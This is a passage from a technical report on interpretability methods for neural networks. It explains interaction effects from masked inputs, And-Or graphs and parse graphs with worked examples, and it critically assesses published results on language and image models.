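where $F(S)$ is the Fourier term of $S$. In the three-input example, {b, c} has a Fourier term of 3/4 and {a, b, c} one of 1/4. The AND effect of {b, c} is therefore 4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 2. If a sampling method dropped the term of 1/4 as too weak, the result would be 3. The factor $2^{|T|}$ is 32 for a pattern of five words, so leaving out several small Fourier terms can create or remove a salient AND pattern.

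These methods also have to assume sparsity. With ten variables, an analyst can compute every effect and see how many are large, but with 100, the analyst can compute them only by assuming that few are large. A good prediction on new random masks is evidence for the assumption, but it can't rule out a strong AND pattern of twenty words, since only about one in a million random masks keeps all twenty.

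## Grouping shared parts into a layered graph

Pruning leaves a flat list of salient patterns. Drawing this list directly gives a three-layer graph of inputs, patterns and root, but the lines between inputs and patterns are hard to follow when there are dozens of patterns. *Towards Axiomatic, Hierarchical, and Symbolic Explanation for Deep Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the And-Or graph paper, introduced a step called "learning hierarchy", which gives recurring groups of variables their own nodes.

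In the drawing for "sit down and take it easy", the coalition β stands for inputs 5 and 6, which occur together in two of the four patterns. Using β shortens {4, 5, 6} to {4, β} and, with α, reduces the pattern "sit down … it easy" from four children to two.

The procedure puts all these coalitions in one layer between the inputs and the patterns. The finished graph therefore has at most four layers, no matter how many coalitions it contains. The grammar for clocks has no such limit, because its parts can have parts of their own.

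### The same scores in a different layout

If $C_S$ is 1 when node $S$ is on and 0 when it is off, then every coalition or pattern $S$ has

$$C_S=\prod_{S'\in \text{Child}(S)}C_{S'}$$

Each pattern is therefore on in the same cases after β replaces 5 and 6. For example, take three patterns over four inputs: {1, 2, 3} with an effect of 3, {2, 3, 4} with an effect of 2, and {1} with an effect of 1. Let β be the coalition of inputs 2 and 3, and the constant be 0.

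| Masked | Patterns on in the flat graph | Patterns on in the layered graph | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {1} | {1, β}, {β, 4}, {1} | 6 |
| 1 | {2, 3, 4} | {β, 4} | 2 |
| 3 | {1} | {1} | 1 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3}, {1} | {1, β}, {1} | 4 |

Both graphs have the same errors on every masked input and explain the same share of the score, so how well a graph matches the network's output can't count as evidence for or against a coalition.

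Grouping doesn't always simplify the drawing either. Here the flat graph has 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 lines between patterns and inputs. The layered graph also has seven lines, five below the patterns and two from β to its members, and it has an extra node. Grouping a coalition of $k$ inputs that $r$ patterns share saves $r(k-1)-k$ lines, so it starts to save lines when three patterns share a pair or two patterns share a group of three.

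### The length of a description

Ren and colleagues choose coalitions using the minimum description length principle, under which the best description is the shortest. Defining "EU" saves space in a text that uses "European Union" fifty times, but it takes more space than it saves if the phrase occurs only once.

The building blocks of the description are the input variables and the coalitions. Its length is

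$$L=-\kappa\sum_m p(m)\log p(m)\;-\;\sum_S p(S)\sum_{m\in\text{Child}(S)}\log p(m)$$

The first term is the code length needed to describe the set of building blocks, and the second is the average code length of a pattern written with them. To get $p(m)$, one adds up the absolute effects of all patterns that have $m$ as a direct child, then divides by the sum of these totals over all building blocks. The code for $m$ has length $-\log p(m)$, so blocks that occur in strong patterns get short codes. A pattern's weight $p(S)$ is its share of $Z$, the sum of the absolute effects of all patterns. Ren and colleagues set the factor $\kappa$ to $10/Z$.

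In the example, $Z=6$. Without β, the totals for inputs 1 to 4 are 4, 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 16. The inputs' code lengths, in natural logarithms, are 1.39, 1.16, 1.16 and 2.08. Spelling out the three patterns takes code lengths of 3.71, 4.41 and 1.39, which average 3.56 with weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

With β, the totals are 4 for input 1, 5 for β and 2 for input 4. Inputs 2 and 3 drop to zero because no pattern has them as direct children any more. The codes for input 1, β and input 4 have lengths of 1.01, 0.79 and 1.70.

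| | Without β | With β |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the building blocks | 2.22 | 1.73 |
| Average cost of a pattern | 3.56 | 1.90 |
| Total length | 5.78 | 3.63 |

The formula simplifies to $L=(\kappa+\bar k)H$, where $\bar k$ is the average number of children per pattern, weighted by absolute effect. The entropy of the building blocks, $H=-\sum_m p(m)\log p(m)$, is low when $p$ is concentrated on a few blocks. β lowers $\bar k$ from 2.67 to 1.83 and $H$ from 1.33 to 1.04.

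This saving of 2.15 excludes the length of β's definition because the published formula, unlike the abbreviation example, does not count definitions. A reader of the graph still needs to know that β stands for inputs 2 and 3. Writing out both inputs once, at their original code lengths of 1.16 each, would add 2.33 and make the description slightly longer than it was without β.

### Adding one coalition at a time

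Trying every possible set of coalitions would take too long, so Ren and colleagues use a greedy procedure:

1. For each possible group of input variables, compute how much the description length would fall if the group became a node.
2. Divide this saving by the number of input variables in the group.
3. Add the group with the largest result, and rewrite the patterns that contain it.
4. Repeat until no group shortens the description, or until the best group occurs in only one pattern.

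In the first round of the example, the candidates are as follows. The starting length is 5.78.

| Group | Patterns that contain it | New length | Saving per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 2 | 3.63 | 1.08 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 1 | 4.98 | 0.27 |
| {2, 4} or {3, 4} | 1 | 5.33 | 0.22 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 5.19 | 0.20 |
| {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 1 | 5.67 | 0.05 |

{2, 3} saves by far the most per variable, so it becomes β. The division in step 2 favours small groups. For example, {1, 2, 3} saves more in total than {2, 4} but less per variable.

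Every group in the table shortens the description, even those that occur in only one pattern, because the description length does not include the groups' definitions. Without the second stopping rule, the procedure could keep adding nodes that no two patterns share. The shortest description of the example, with a length of 2.70, gives {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} one node each, so every pattern has a single child. This graph would have an extra layer but no shared parts.

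The second rule ends the search in the next round, leaving β as the only coalition. The best remaining group, {2, 3, 4}, would shorten the description from 3.63 to 3.36, but only one pattern contains it.

Ren and colleagues state that the time for this step grows with the square of the number of salient patterns, so twice as many patterns take about four times as long. This is still little time compared with running the network on every masked input. Explaining one input to a five-layer network for census data took an average of 0.018 seconds, about the same as for Shapley values. An And-Or graph for a face photograph took 4.03 seconds. They don't report the time for grouping separately.

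### How the layers depend on the formula

Changing the unit of the score can change the grouping. Suppose a network predicts how many bikes people will rent, and it has four salient patterns. The patterns {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} have effects of 20 bikes each, and {1} and {2} have effects of 10 each. The group {1, 2} saves 0.27 per variable, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} save 0.24, and every other group saves less. The procedure therefore adds {1, 2} as a coalition.

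If the score counts bikes in tens instead, the effects are 2 and 1. The saving per variable is 0.13 for {1, 2} and 0.20 for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. The best group occurs in only one pattern, so the published rule stops the search immediately and the graph stays flat. The network and its predictions are the same in both cases. The result changes because $\kappa=10/Z$ depends on the unit, while the rest of the formula depends only on the relative sizes of the effects.

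In the worked example, β is not itself a pattern, so its effect is 0. The procedure selects it because it occurs in strong patterns, whether they raise or lower the score. If {2, 3, 4} had an effect of −2 instead of 2, the description lengths would be the same and β would still become a node, even though one pattern containing it would raise the score and another would lower it.

A coalition such as "it … easy" indicates only that the two words recur in the salient patterns. The pair may not influence the output consistently, and the network may not have an internal unit for it. Reporting the flat list of effects next to the layered graph would let readers check which nodes affect the score and which only organise the drawing.

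### Graph size and network size

The size of a graph depends on how much of the score the analyst wants to explain. On the TV news, census and bike rental data, Ren and colleagues found that the numbers of nodes and edges rose with the share of effects explained. Two networks can therefore be compared fairly only at the same share. At a fixed share, learning the masking values reduced the numbers of nodes, edges and patterns.

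Adversarial training led to smaller graphs on the census and bike data too, but the networks became worse at their tasks. Accuracy on the census data fell by between 1.2 and 4.1 percentage points, and the mean squared error on the bike data rose by 43% for one network and 26% for another. The graphs may therefore be smaller partly because the networks learned less. That explanation fits the TV news data less well, since two of the three networks trained on it became slightly more accurate.

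Ren and colleagues also trained networks with different numbers of layers and compared the number of nodes in each network's graph with the network's depth and number of parameters. A larger network did not always have a larger graph. They conclude that a more complex network doesn't necessarily encode more complex features.

The result was fairly predictable for one of the two datasets, which consisted of formulas such as $x_1x_3+x_3x_4x_5+x_4x_6$, whose variables are all 0 or 1. If 0 is the masking value, this formula has three patterns when all variables are present, and any network that has learned it accurately must have almost the same scores and the same three strong patterns, regardless of its depth. The result for the other dataset, the census table, is more informative because the table has no known formula. But all the networks had the same twelve columns as inputs, which limits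 the size of the graph however large the network is. A larger network may also use its extra parameters to handle many different inputs correctly, which a graph of one input can't show.

### Trees instead of graphs

*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) describes another kind of hierarchy, a tree that arranges the words of a sentence according to how they interact in a language network. Its examples include trees for the language model BERT after training on film reviews and on judgments of whether sentences are grammatical.

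In a tree, each group belongs to only one larger group, so two groups either nest or have no words in common. The patterns {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} overlap without nesting, so a tree cannot have a node for both, but an And-Or graph can, with β as a shared child. Allowing such overlaps makes graphs harder to read, because an And-Or graph over six words may have dozens of patterns, while a tree has at most five groups of two or more words. Trees are also easier to compare with the grammar of a sentence, and the paper measures how well its trees fit syntactic trees.

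The paper also tests its method on 2,048 artificial models made of AND and OR operations. Half have AND operations on the first level and OR operations on the second, and the rest reverse this order. The true groups are known, so the test can check the hierarchy. Ren and colleagues' tests on artificial functions check the patterns and their effects but not the coalitions.

Suppose a model's score is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both present or $c$ and $d$ are both present, and 0 otherwise. The AND effects are then 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {c, d} and −1 for all four together. The published grouping procedure makes {a, b} and {c, d} into coalitions, which shortens the description from 8.32 to 3.23, so the graph recovers the true groups.

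Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of $a$ and $b$ and at least one of $c$ and $d$ are present. Representing this score takes nine AND patterns, each with an effect of 1 or −1. Making {a, b} a coalition would lengthen the description from 5.24 to 5.34. The program instead starts with a coalition of one variable from each group, such as {a, c}, which shortens the description to 5.02. The true groups, {a, b} and {c, d}, are sets of alternatives, but a coalition can only represent variables that must all be present. Choosing {a, d}, {b, c} or {b, d} would shorten the description by the same amount as {a, c}, so how the program breaks ties determines which pair gets its own node first.

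## Reading the parse graph of the strongest pattern

A finished And-Or graph may contain dozens of patterns. A reader who wants the main reason for a prediction usually starts with the strongest one, which takes four steps:

1. Rank the patterns by the absolute size of their effects, so that −6 comes before 5.
2. Take the pattern at the top of the list.
3. Follow its edges down, through any coalitions, to the input variables.
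4. Read the sign of the effect. If the score is the log odds of a class, a positive effect is evidence for that class and a negative effect is evidence against it.

In Ren and colleagues' graph for a handwritten 4, the coloured parse graph belongs to the pattern made of pieces 1, 2 and 3 of the digit. The same three pieces form a coalition, so the parse graph runs from the pattern to the coalition and then to the pieces. The full graph has four more coalitions, three of which contain piece 6, but this parse graph includes none of them.

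Ren and colleagues sometimes colour the strongest pattern and sometimes a random one. In the captions for the adversarially trained networks, they call the coloured pattern only "a specific causal pattern".

Picking out one pattern is a way of displaying the graph and is not part of the network's computation. The graph's total includes every pattern that is on, whether or not it is coloured.

The colours are easy to misread because they mean different things on nodes and edges. A red node is a pattern with a positive effect, and a blue node is one with a negative effect. Red edges usually mark the parse graph on display, so they can lead to a blue node. In the graphs for misjudged film reviews, however, red edges mark patterns that favour the right answer, and blue edges mark those that favour the wrong one.

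### Seven effects for three words

Ren and colleagues list the effects of every combination of "not", "very" and "smart" in the review "it's just not very smart". The network is an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and its score measures positive sentiment. The last column below gives each effect's absolute value as a share of the total for all seven, 38.568.

| Pattern | Effect | Share |
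|---|---|---|
| {not, smart} | −13.481 | 35.0% |
| {not, very} | −12.826 | 33.3% |
| {smart} | 6.568 | 17.0% |
| {very, smart} | 3.720 | 9.6% |
| {not} | 0.939 | 2.4% |
| {not, very, smart} | 0.837 | 2.2% |
| {very} | −0.197 | 0.5% |

The strongest of these patterns is {not, smart}. Its parse graph has two edges, one to each word, and the pattern's effect is negative. The pattern is a sensible reading of the review, but it accounts for only about a third of the total absolute effect.

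{not, smart} also ranks only just above {not, very}. If the network's score for "smart" alone had been 0.66 (about a tenth) lower, {not, very} would have come first. A slightly different masking value could easily cause a change of that size and make "not very" the headline explanation.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the score. As explained earlier, these effects are too large for a probability score and are probably in log odds or logits. Suppose the scores are log odds and the network gives the fully masked sentence a 50% chance of being positive. Converting all eight scores to probabilities and recomputing the effects then gives −1.21 for {not, smart}, −0.67 for {not, very} and 0.67 for the three words together.

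The three-word pattern would rise from sixth place to third, almost level with {not, very}. This is the earlier ceiling effect in reverse, because once either pair has brought the probability close to zero, the other pair can hardly lower it further.

### An effect is not the result of removing a word

Masking a word removes the effects of all patterns that contain it, not just the strongest one. For an input variable $i$, the total change is

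$$v(x_N)-v(x_{N\setminus\{i\}})=\sum_{S\ni i}w_S$$

where $N$ is the set of all input variables. For the three words, with the rest of the sentence masked throughout, the changes are as follows.

| Word masked | Patterns that switch off | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| not | {not}, {not, smart}, {not, very}, {not, very, smart} | +24.5 |
| very | {very}, {not, very}, {very, smart}, {not, very, smart} | +8.5 |
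| smart | {smart}, {not, smart}, {very, smart}, {not, very, smart} | +2.4 |

Removing "smart" eliminates the −13.5 effect of {not, smart}, but the score rises by only 2.4 because the positive effects of {smart} and {very, smart} disappear too. The network gives the remaining words, "not very", a strongly negative score even with no adjective after them.

Masking "not" raises the score by 24.5, almost twice the effect of the strongest pattern, because it also switches off {not, very}. Masking both "not" and "smart" raises the score by 14.2. This is close to the 13.5 for {not, smart} by coincidence, because the masking switches off six of the seven patterns, and the five besides {not, smart} add up to only −0.8.

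Any choice of masked words that switches off {not, smart} also switches off at least one other effect. A single masked input could isolate a pattern only if one of the pattern's members had no other effects, or if those other effects cancelled out.

The effect of {not, smart} is the amount by which "not" changes the contribution of "smart" to the score. Here, "not" reverses that contribution. With "very" masked, restoring "smart" raises the score by 6.568 if "not" is also masked, but lowers it by 6.913 if "not" is present. Subtracting the first change from the second gives an effect of −13.481.

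The comparison gives the same difference, −13.481, when the two words swap roles. "Not" raises the score by 0.939 on its own and lowers it by 12.542 when "smart" is present. In grammar, "not" modifies "smart", but an And node treats its members alike, so a parse graph can't show which word acts on which.

The comparison gives a different number if "very" is present throughout. Restoring "smart" then raises the score by 10.288 without "not" and lowers it by 2.356 with "not", a difference of −12.644. Ren and colleagues prove that, in general, the joint contribution of a group in a given context is the group's own effect plus the effects of all patterns that combine the group with variables from that context. Here the context is "very", and the sum is −13.481 + 0.837 = −12.644.

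The contribution of "smart" can therefore be measured in several valid ways, and the results differ even in sign. Its own effect, which is its contribution when no other word is present, is +6.6. Its Shapley value among the three words is +2.0, and its contribution when "not" and "very" are both present is −2.4. A parse graph for {smart} would show only the +6.6.

All of these changes assume that the remaining words stay masked. Counting "'s" and the full stop, the sentence has seven parts, so 64 patterns contain "smart". Besides the four above, Ren and colleagues list three of these patterns, each with a negative effect:

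- {just, not, smart, .}: −1.616
- {'s, just, not, very, smart}: −1.172
- {just, not, very, smart}: −0.715

Masking "smart" in the complete sentence also switches these off, which adds 3.5 to the rise of 2.4. The 57 other patterns could move the result in either direction. The reliable way to find the total effect is to run the network on the sentence with "smart" masked, which takes only one extra run. Anyone who has built the complete graph already has the result.

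### Published examples

Ren and colleagues show three graphs for correct predictions in their main paper. The last column in this table gives a lower bound on the difference between each graph's total and the network's score on the original input.

| Input | Prediction | Score | Ratio explained | Error of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from CoLA | grammatical | 5.94 | 99.12% | at least 0.05 |
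| Film review from SST-2 | positive | 15.97 | 95.80% | at least 0.67 |
| Digit from MNIST | 4 | 9.01 | 98.11% | at least 0.17 |

CoLA is a collection of sentences labeled for grammatical acceptability, and SST-2 is a collection of film reviews labeled for sentiment. The bound follows from the definition of the ratio, $R=W/(W+|\Delta|)$. The error $|\Delta|$ equals $(1-R)(W+|\Delta|)$, and $W+|\Delta|$ can't be smaller than the absolute score. If positive and negative effects cancel, $W$ is larger and so is the error.

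Ren and colleagues conclude that the graphs picked out meaningful word collocations and typical digit shapes. They judged this by eye, as they did with the face graphs, and a pattern can look meaningful to a person without being a good guide to the network's behaviour.

The digit networks were more than 99.4% accurate. The two film-review networks were 86.8% and 78.2% accurate, and the two grammar networks only 64.4% and 65.8%, where random guessing would give 50%. A phrase that looks like a grammatical unit in a CoLA graph therefore comes from a network that was wrong about a third of the time.

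### Tracing wrong predictions

Two more graphs show CoLA sentences that a network misjudged. In one, the network accepted an ungrammatical sentence, and the coloured pattern, {she, was}, has an effect of −4.28. In the other, it rejected a grammatical sentence, and the coloured pattern, {John, placed}, has an effect of −3.92.

The score here is the log odds of the correct class. For the sentence with "she was", the correct class is "ungrammatical", so an effect of −4.28 divides the odds of "ungrammatical" by about 72 and pushes the network towards its mistake. For the sentence with "John placed", the correct class is "grammatical", and an effect of −3.92 divides the odds of "grammatical" by about 50.

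Ren and colleagues describe "she was" differently in their text, writing that the network had mistakenly learned to treat this correct piece of grammar as lowering the acceptability of the whole sentence. But the sentence was ungrammatical, so lowering its acceptability would have helped the network get the answer right. It is more plausible, and consistent with the definition of the score, that the correct phrase made the network too likely to accept a faulty sentence. For "John placed", the text is consistent with the definition: the phrase made the network less likely to accept a correct sentence.

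These patterns may not have caused the errors, although Ren and colleagues present them as the flaws responsible. They chose at random which patterns to colour, so there is no reason to think these were the most important ones. A pattern that favours the wrong answer may also be too weak to have decided it, which one can check by subtracting its effect from the score. If the log odds of the correct class were −3, removing an effect of −4.28 would bring them to +1.28 and reverse the prediction. If they were −10, the network would still be wrong without this pattern.

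The explanation for "she was" may also miss the cause of the error. The phrase is correct English, and in most sentences it reasonably counts in favour of acceptability. The network may have failed because it had no strong pattern for the actual mistake elsewhere in the sentence. A parse graph can only trace patterns that exist, so it can't show that one is missing.

The misjudged film reviews raise the same issue. Ren and colleagues trace three errors to words whose local sentiment influenced how the network judged the whole sentence: "originality" and "cleverness" in one review, "originality" and "delight" in another, and "painfully" and "bad" in a third. A network that classifies reviews well should also respond to such words. To show that a response is a flaw, one would have to compare it with how the same words affect reviews that the network classifies correctly.

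The graphs for these reviews have an advantage over the others, since their two edge colours show evidence for the right and wrong answers in the same drawing. This is particularly useful for errors, where a reader wants to know why the evidence for the right answer wasn't enough.

### When one parse graph is enough

A single parse graph summarises a prediction well if its pattern accounts for most of the total absolute effect and the other patterns' effects are too small to change the outcome. The ideal case is a score with only one pattern.

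Sometimes patterns tie for strongest. In the earlier example with three inputs, {b, c} and {a, b, c} both had an effect of 2, so the choice between them would be arbitrary.

The strongest pattern can also oppose the prediction. Suppose the constant is 0 and a graph has three patterns with effects of −3, 2 and 2. The total is +1, but ranking by absolute size puts the −3 pattern first, and its parse graph would explain why the network nearly gave the other answer. Showing both the strongest pattern for the prediction and the strongest one against it is safer.

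Explaining the review "it's just not very smart" takes at least two parse graphs. The seven effects in the table add up to −14.44. Removing only {not, smart} leaves −0.96, and removing only {not, very} leaves −1.61, but removing both leaves +11.87. Either pattern is therefore enough to keep the total negative without the other, which a parse graph of {not, smart} alone would not show.

A simple way to decide how many patterns to show is to compare the sum of their signed effects with the sum of the absolute effects of all the others, counting the constant as a pattern. If the first sum is larger in absolute size, the other patterns can't reverse the sign even if they all push the opposite way.

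For the three words, measured relative to the fully masked sentence, {not, smart} alone fails this check because the other six effects have a total absolute size of 25.1. Adding {not, very} brings the displayed total to −26.3 and leaves five effects with a total absolute size of 12.3, so two parse graphs are enough to determine the sign. A complete analysis of the sentence would apply the same check to all 128 effects.

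The check also shows when parse graphs are the wrong format. If a graph has 50 patterns of equal strength, a reader needs 26 of them to pass the check, even if all 50 have effects in the same direction. A ranked list of effects is then easier to read than 26 coloured paths through one drawing.

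## And-Or graphs built from a network's internal units

An older method produces parse graphs that end at units inside the network, rather than at words or pieces of an image like those described so far. Quanshi Zhang, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues developed it for image networks at the University of California, Los Angeles, several years before Zhang's group in Shanghai turned to masked inputs. Its And-Or graphs are closer to the grammar for clocks, because their Or nodes represent a choice between alternatives.

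The method applies to convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network slides many *filters*, which are small sets of learned numbers, across the output of the layer below. A filter's responses at all positions form its feature map. Each number on that map is the activation of one *unit*, which represents the filter at one position.

These units are not easy to interpret because one filter may respond to more than one part of an object, such as the head and the neck of a horse, and some of the peaks on its feature map are noise.

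### Explanatory graphs

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via An Explanatory Graph*, sort these peaks without human labels. They assume that a peak marking a part of the object, unlike one caused by noise, will have peaks from other filters nearby, at roughly the same distances in every image.

An *explanatory graph* has one layer for each convolutional layer it covers. Each node represents one part that a filter responds to, so a filter that responds to both heads and necks needs at least two nodes. Edges connect nodes in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together and keep a steady distance from each other.

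The procedure starts at the highest layer, where units respond to large parts, and works down. It links each lower node $V$ to 15 nodes in the layer above. In a given image, each upper node $V'$ predicts that $V$ will be at

$$p_{V'}+\mu_V-\mu_{V'}$$

where $p_{V'}$ is the position of $V'$ in this image, and $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the usual positions of the two nodes. If a horse's face is 30 pixels further left than usual, for example, the node for its ear should be 30 pixels further left too.

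The procedure learns the usual positions by treating a strong activation as many points at the same place and grouping the points into clusters, one for each node. An extra component absorbs points that fit no node, which removes much of the noise. On a new image, each node selects the unit with the best combination of activation and position.

The researchers built explanatory graphs for four networks and 37 categories of animals. They report that each node consistently represented the same part across images. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, an extended version of the work, also reports that the nodes kept steadier positions than the features found by other methods. The procedure favours nodes with steady positions relative to each other, which accounts for some of this stability. But the test measures distances to parts that people had labelled, and the procedure never used those labels.

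In its conclusion, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) calls the graph "just a rough representation of CNN knowledge" and notes that textures remain hard to separate. If a network recognises zebras mainly by their stripes, a graph of parts may omit most of the evidence the network uses.

### Attaching units to a named part

The nodes of an explanatory graph have no names, and the graph doesn't group them into alternative forms of a part. And-Or graphs do both, with the help of a few human labels. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, built such graphs before the explanatory graph existed, taking the units directly from the feature maps. Their graphs have four layers:

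| Layer | Type of node | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | Or | a sheep's head |
| Part template | And | a black sheep's head from the front |
| Latent pattern | Or | a corner of the nose |
| Unit | terminal | one filter at one position |

Unlike the patterns in the earlier sections, a *latent pattern* covers a square on one filter's feature map, a third as wide and as high as the map. Its children are the units in that square, which allows for small shifts in position, since the corner of the nose may be slightly higher in one picture than in another. Some latent patterns represent the surroundings of a part, such as the neck next to a head.

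The researchers build the graph as follows.

1. Take VGG-16, an image network trained on 1.3 million photographs, and train it further to distinguish one kind of animal from other images. Its weights don't change after this step.
2. Draw a box around the part in a few images, and assign each box to a template, such as "front view". This fixes the top two layers of the graph.
3. List every possible latent pattern in the last nine convolutional layers, by going through all filters and positions.
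4. Rate each candidate. A good one responds strongly in the labelled images and predicts where the part is. It also appears often in unlabelled images of the animal, close to its usual place, and is not far from the part.
5. Keep the best candidates in each layer, and remove near-duplicates on the same feature map.

Most of the evidence in step 4 can come from unlabelled images, so a few boxes are enough. In the 2016 experiments, graphs built with three boxes per part averaged 4,576 latent patterns per template and 136 units per latent pattern.

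*Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* adds a way to choose which images to label. The program uses the current graph to locate the part in all unlabelled images, then shows a person one of its guesses. The person can confirm the guess, correct only the position, correct both the position and the template, define a new template, or report that the part isn't visible. Both kinds of correction and new templates require a new box, which the program uses to refine a branch of the graph or add one.

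The program picks the image whose label should improve the graph most across the whole collection. It estimates how much labelling one image helps with another by multiplying the labelled image's own gain by $e^{-4d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two images in the network's top convolutional layer. An image at a distance of 0.1 should gain 67% as much as the labelled image, and one at 0.5 only 14%. The program therefore tends to pick common poses that the graph handles badly over strange ones that occur once.

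As people drew more boxes, the graphs grew mainly by adding templates. The average number of templates rose from 3.2 with five boxes to 15.8 with 30, so each template was based on about two boxes. The researchers acknowledge that the differences between templates were often vague and that an annotator could assign a part to either of two templates. The alternatives at the top of the graph therefore depend on the annotator's arbitrary decisions as well as on the network.

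### Parsing by choosing the best child

To find a part in a new image, the program works up from the units and computes a score for how well each node fits the image. The papers call this an inference score, but this report calls it *fit* to avoid confusion with the network's score for a class.

A unit's fit depends on its activation, its distance from the usual position of the latent pattern, and its agreement with nearby latent patterns in the layer above. The latent pattern then takes the fit and position of its best unit. From that position, it predicts the centre of the part. A template chooses the centre $p$ that best satisfies all its latent patterns together:

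$$q(v)=\max_p\sum_{u}\Big[q(u)-\lambda\min\big(\lVert \hat p_u-p\rVert^2,\;d^2\big)\Big]$$

Here $q(v)$ is the template's fit, $q(u)$ is the fit of latent pattern $u$, $\hat p_u$ is the centre that $u$ predicts, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The penalty for a wrong prediction stops growing at $d=37$ pixels, so a few badly misplaced latent patterns can't move the whole part away from its correct position. The top Or node then chooses the template with the best fit.

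Here is an invented example with two templates for a sheep's head, each with two latent patterns.

| Template | Latent pattern | Fit of its units | Best | Position penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | eye | 2, 7, 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Side view | nose | 3, 1, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Front view | left eye | 6, 2, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Front view | nose | 1, 4, 2 | 4 | 1 |

The side view has a fit of 7 − 1 + 5 − 0 = 11 and the front view has a fit of 6 − 2 + 4 − 1 = 7, so the program chooses the side view. The parse graph runs from the head to the side view, then to the eye and the nose, and ends at the eye's second unit and the nose's third. It shows which units the program used to locate the head.

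An And node in these graphs adds up evidence from its children, so it doesn't need all of them. If wool hides the animal's eye, the side view fits less well, but the nose still counts as evidence for it. In Ren and colleagues' graphs, by contrast, masking one member of a pattern removes the pattern's whole effect.

A latent pattern selects a unit even when none in its square is active. That unit gets a fixed low value in place of its activation and still appears in the parse graph, so a unit's presence there doesn't prove that it responded to the image.

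Real parse graphs are far larger than this example. With 30 boxes per part, each template had an average of 3,837 latent patterns, and a parse graph includes one chosen unit for each. These graphs are too large to read node by node, so the researchers showed what they contain by using a second network to turn the selected activations from three of the layers back into pictures.

### Accuracy in locating parts

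The 2016 experiments compared the And-Or graphs with other methods that learned from the same boxes. These included several models that represent an object as movable parts, and Fast R-CNN, a neural network for detecting objects. The table gives the percentage of images in which each method, after training on three boxes, predicted a centre inside the true box.

| Part | Dataset | And-Or graph | Best other method |
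|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Pascal VOC, six animals | 73.0% | 35.3% |
| Torso | Pascal VOC, six animals | 87.7% | 68.6% |
| Head | ImageNet, 30 animals | 83.2% | 46.9% |
| Front legs | ImageNet, animals with labelled legs | 71.2% | 40.6% |

With 12 boxes instead of three, the graph's result for heads in Pascal VOC rose only from 73.0% to 75.1%, while Fast R-CNN's rose from 32.7% to 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three boxes were nearly enough to find the relevant units.

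The lead almost disappears under a stricter measure, which requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least half of their combined area. With 12 boxes, the graphs found 34.6% of the heads in Pascal VOC, compared with 31.3% for Fast R-CNN. The graphs give every box of a template the same size, so a box can be centred correctly on a head but be the wrong size.

The experiments with questions measured the distance between the predicted and true centres, divided by the diagonal of the whole animal. The table's Fast R-CNN results are for the version trained first on boxes around whole animals and then on parts.

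| Part | And-Or graph | Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Bird foreheads | 0.063 with 10 boxes, 0.043 with 20 | 0.199 with 60 boxes |
| Heads of 30 animals | 0.113 with 10, 0.091 with 30 | 0.105 with 30 |
| Heads, Pascal VOC | 0.148 with 10 | 0.232 with 10, 0.161 with 30 |
| Necks, Pascal VOC | 0.152 with 10 | 0.309 with 10, 0.244 with 30 |

An error of 0.043 is about 9 pixels for a bird that measures 200 pixels from corner to corner. The graphs did best on birds. On the heads of 30 animals, their error was only 13% lower than Fast R-CNN's when both used 30 boxes, and slightly higher when the graphs used 10 boxes and Fast R-CNN used 30.

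On the birds, an And-Or graph trained on 20 boxes had an error of 0.043 when the images were chosen by questions, compared with 0.108 when they were chosen at random. The program asked 112 questions to get the 20 boxes in the first case, so a person also checked 92 guesses without drawing anything. The number of boxes therefore understates the human work, although checking a guess is quicker than drawing a box.

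All these tests used images cropped to the animal, so they measure how well a method finds a part such as a sheep's head when the sheep's location is already given.

### Locating a head and recognising a sheep

These results are good evidence that the network's units carry information about where parts are. The researchers kept the weights fixed while building the graphs, so the network must have learned this information earlier, when it was trained to classify whole images, and not from the few boxes.

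It doesn't follow that the network uses this information to classify. The procedure selects units that help to find the head, without using the network's score for "sheep". VGG-16 computes that score in three layers that come after those in the graph and may give the selected units little weight. For instance, the neck can be a reliable guide to the position of the head even if the network would recognise the sheep equally well without the neck.

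Zhang and colleagues note from their earlier research that a network may use features of a person's hair to decide whether the person is smiling. An And-Or graph built for the mouth in such a network will still locate the mouth accurately if enough units respond to the lips and chin. A reader could then easily conclude that the network judges smiles by the mouth, even though it uses features of the hair.

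The person who draws the boxes also chooses the part. They can request a graph of the head, the torso or the front legs, and the procedure will return the best units it can find for each. A node called "head" is therefore not evidence that heads affect the classifier's output.

One could test this by zeroing the selected units and comparing the drop in the "sheep" score with the drop from zeroing equally active units elsewhere in the same layers. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* instead measures how accurately the graphs locate parts and how strongly the selected units respond.

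The object detector that Wu, Sun and colleagues built in 2017 avoids this gap. The 2018 survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* lists it among models designed to be explainable, separately from methods that extract graphs from trained networks. The detector finds the best parse as a step in computing its answer, so a different parse can change what it detects. But this approach can't explain a classifier that was trained without an And-Or graph in its design.

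## Testing whether the extracted patterns are right

Graphs built from masked inputs are harder to test than a program that locates a sheep's head, where a person can mark the right answer. Usually there is no known right answer for the graphs, because nobody knows in advance which patterns a trained network should have. Researchers have therefore tested them indirectly, but only some of these tests had a real chance of failing.

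### Output matching against other methods

Ren and colleagues compared their effects with the numbers from several older methods. For each masked input, they added up a method's numbers for the variables and groups that were present. They then calculated the mean squared difference between these sums and the network's scores.

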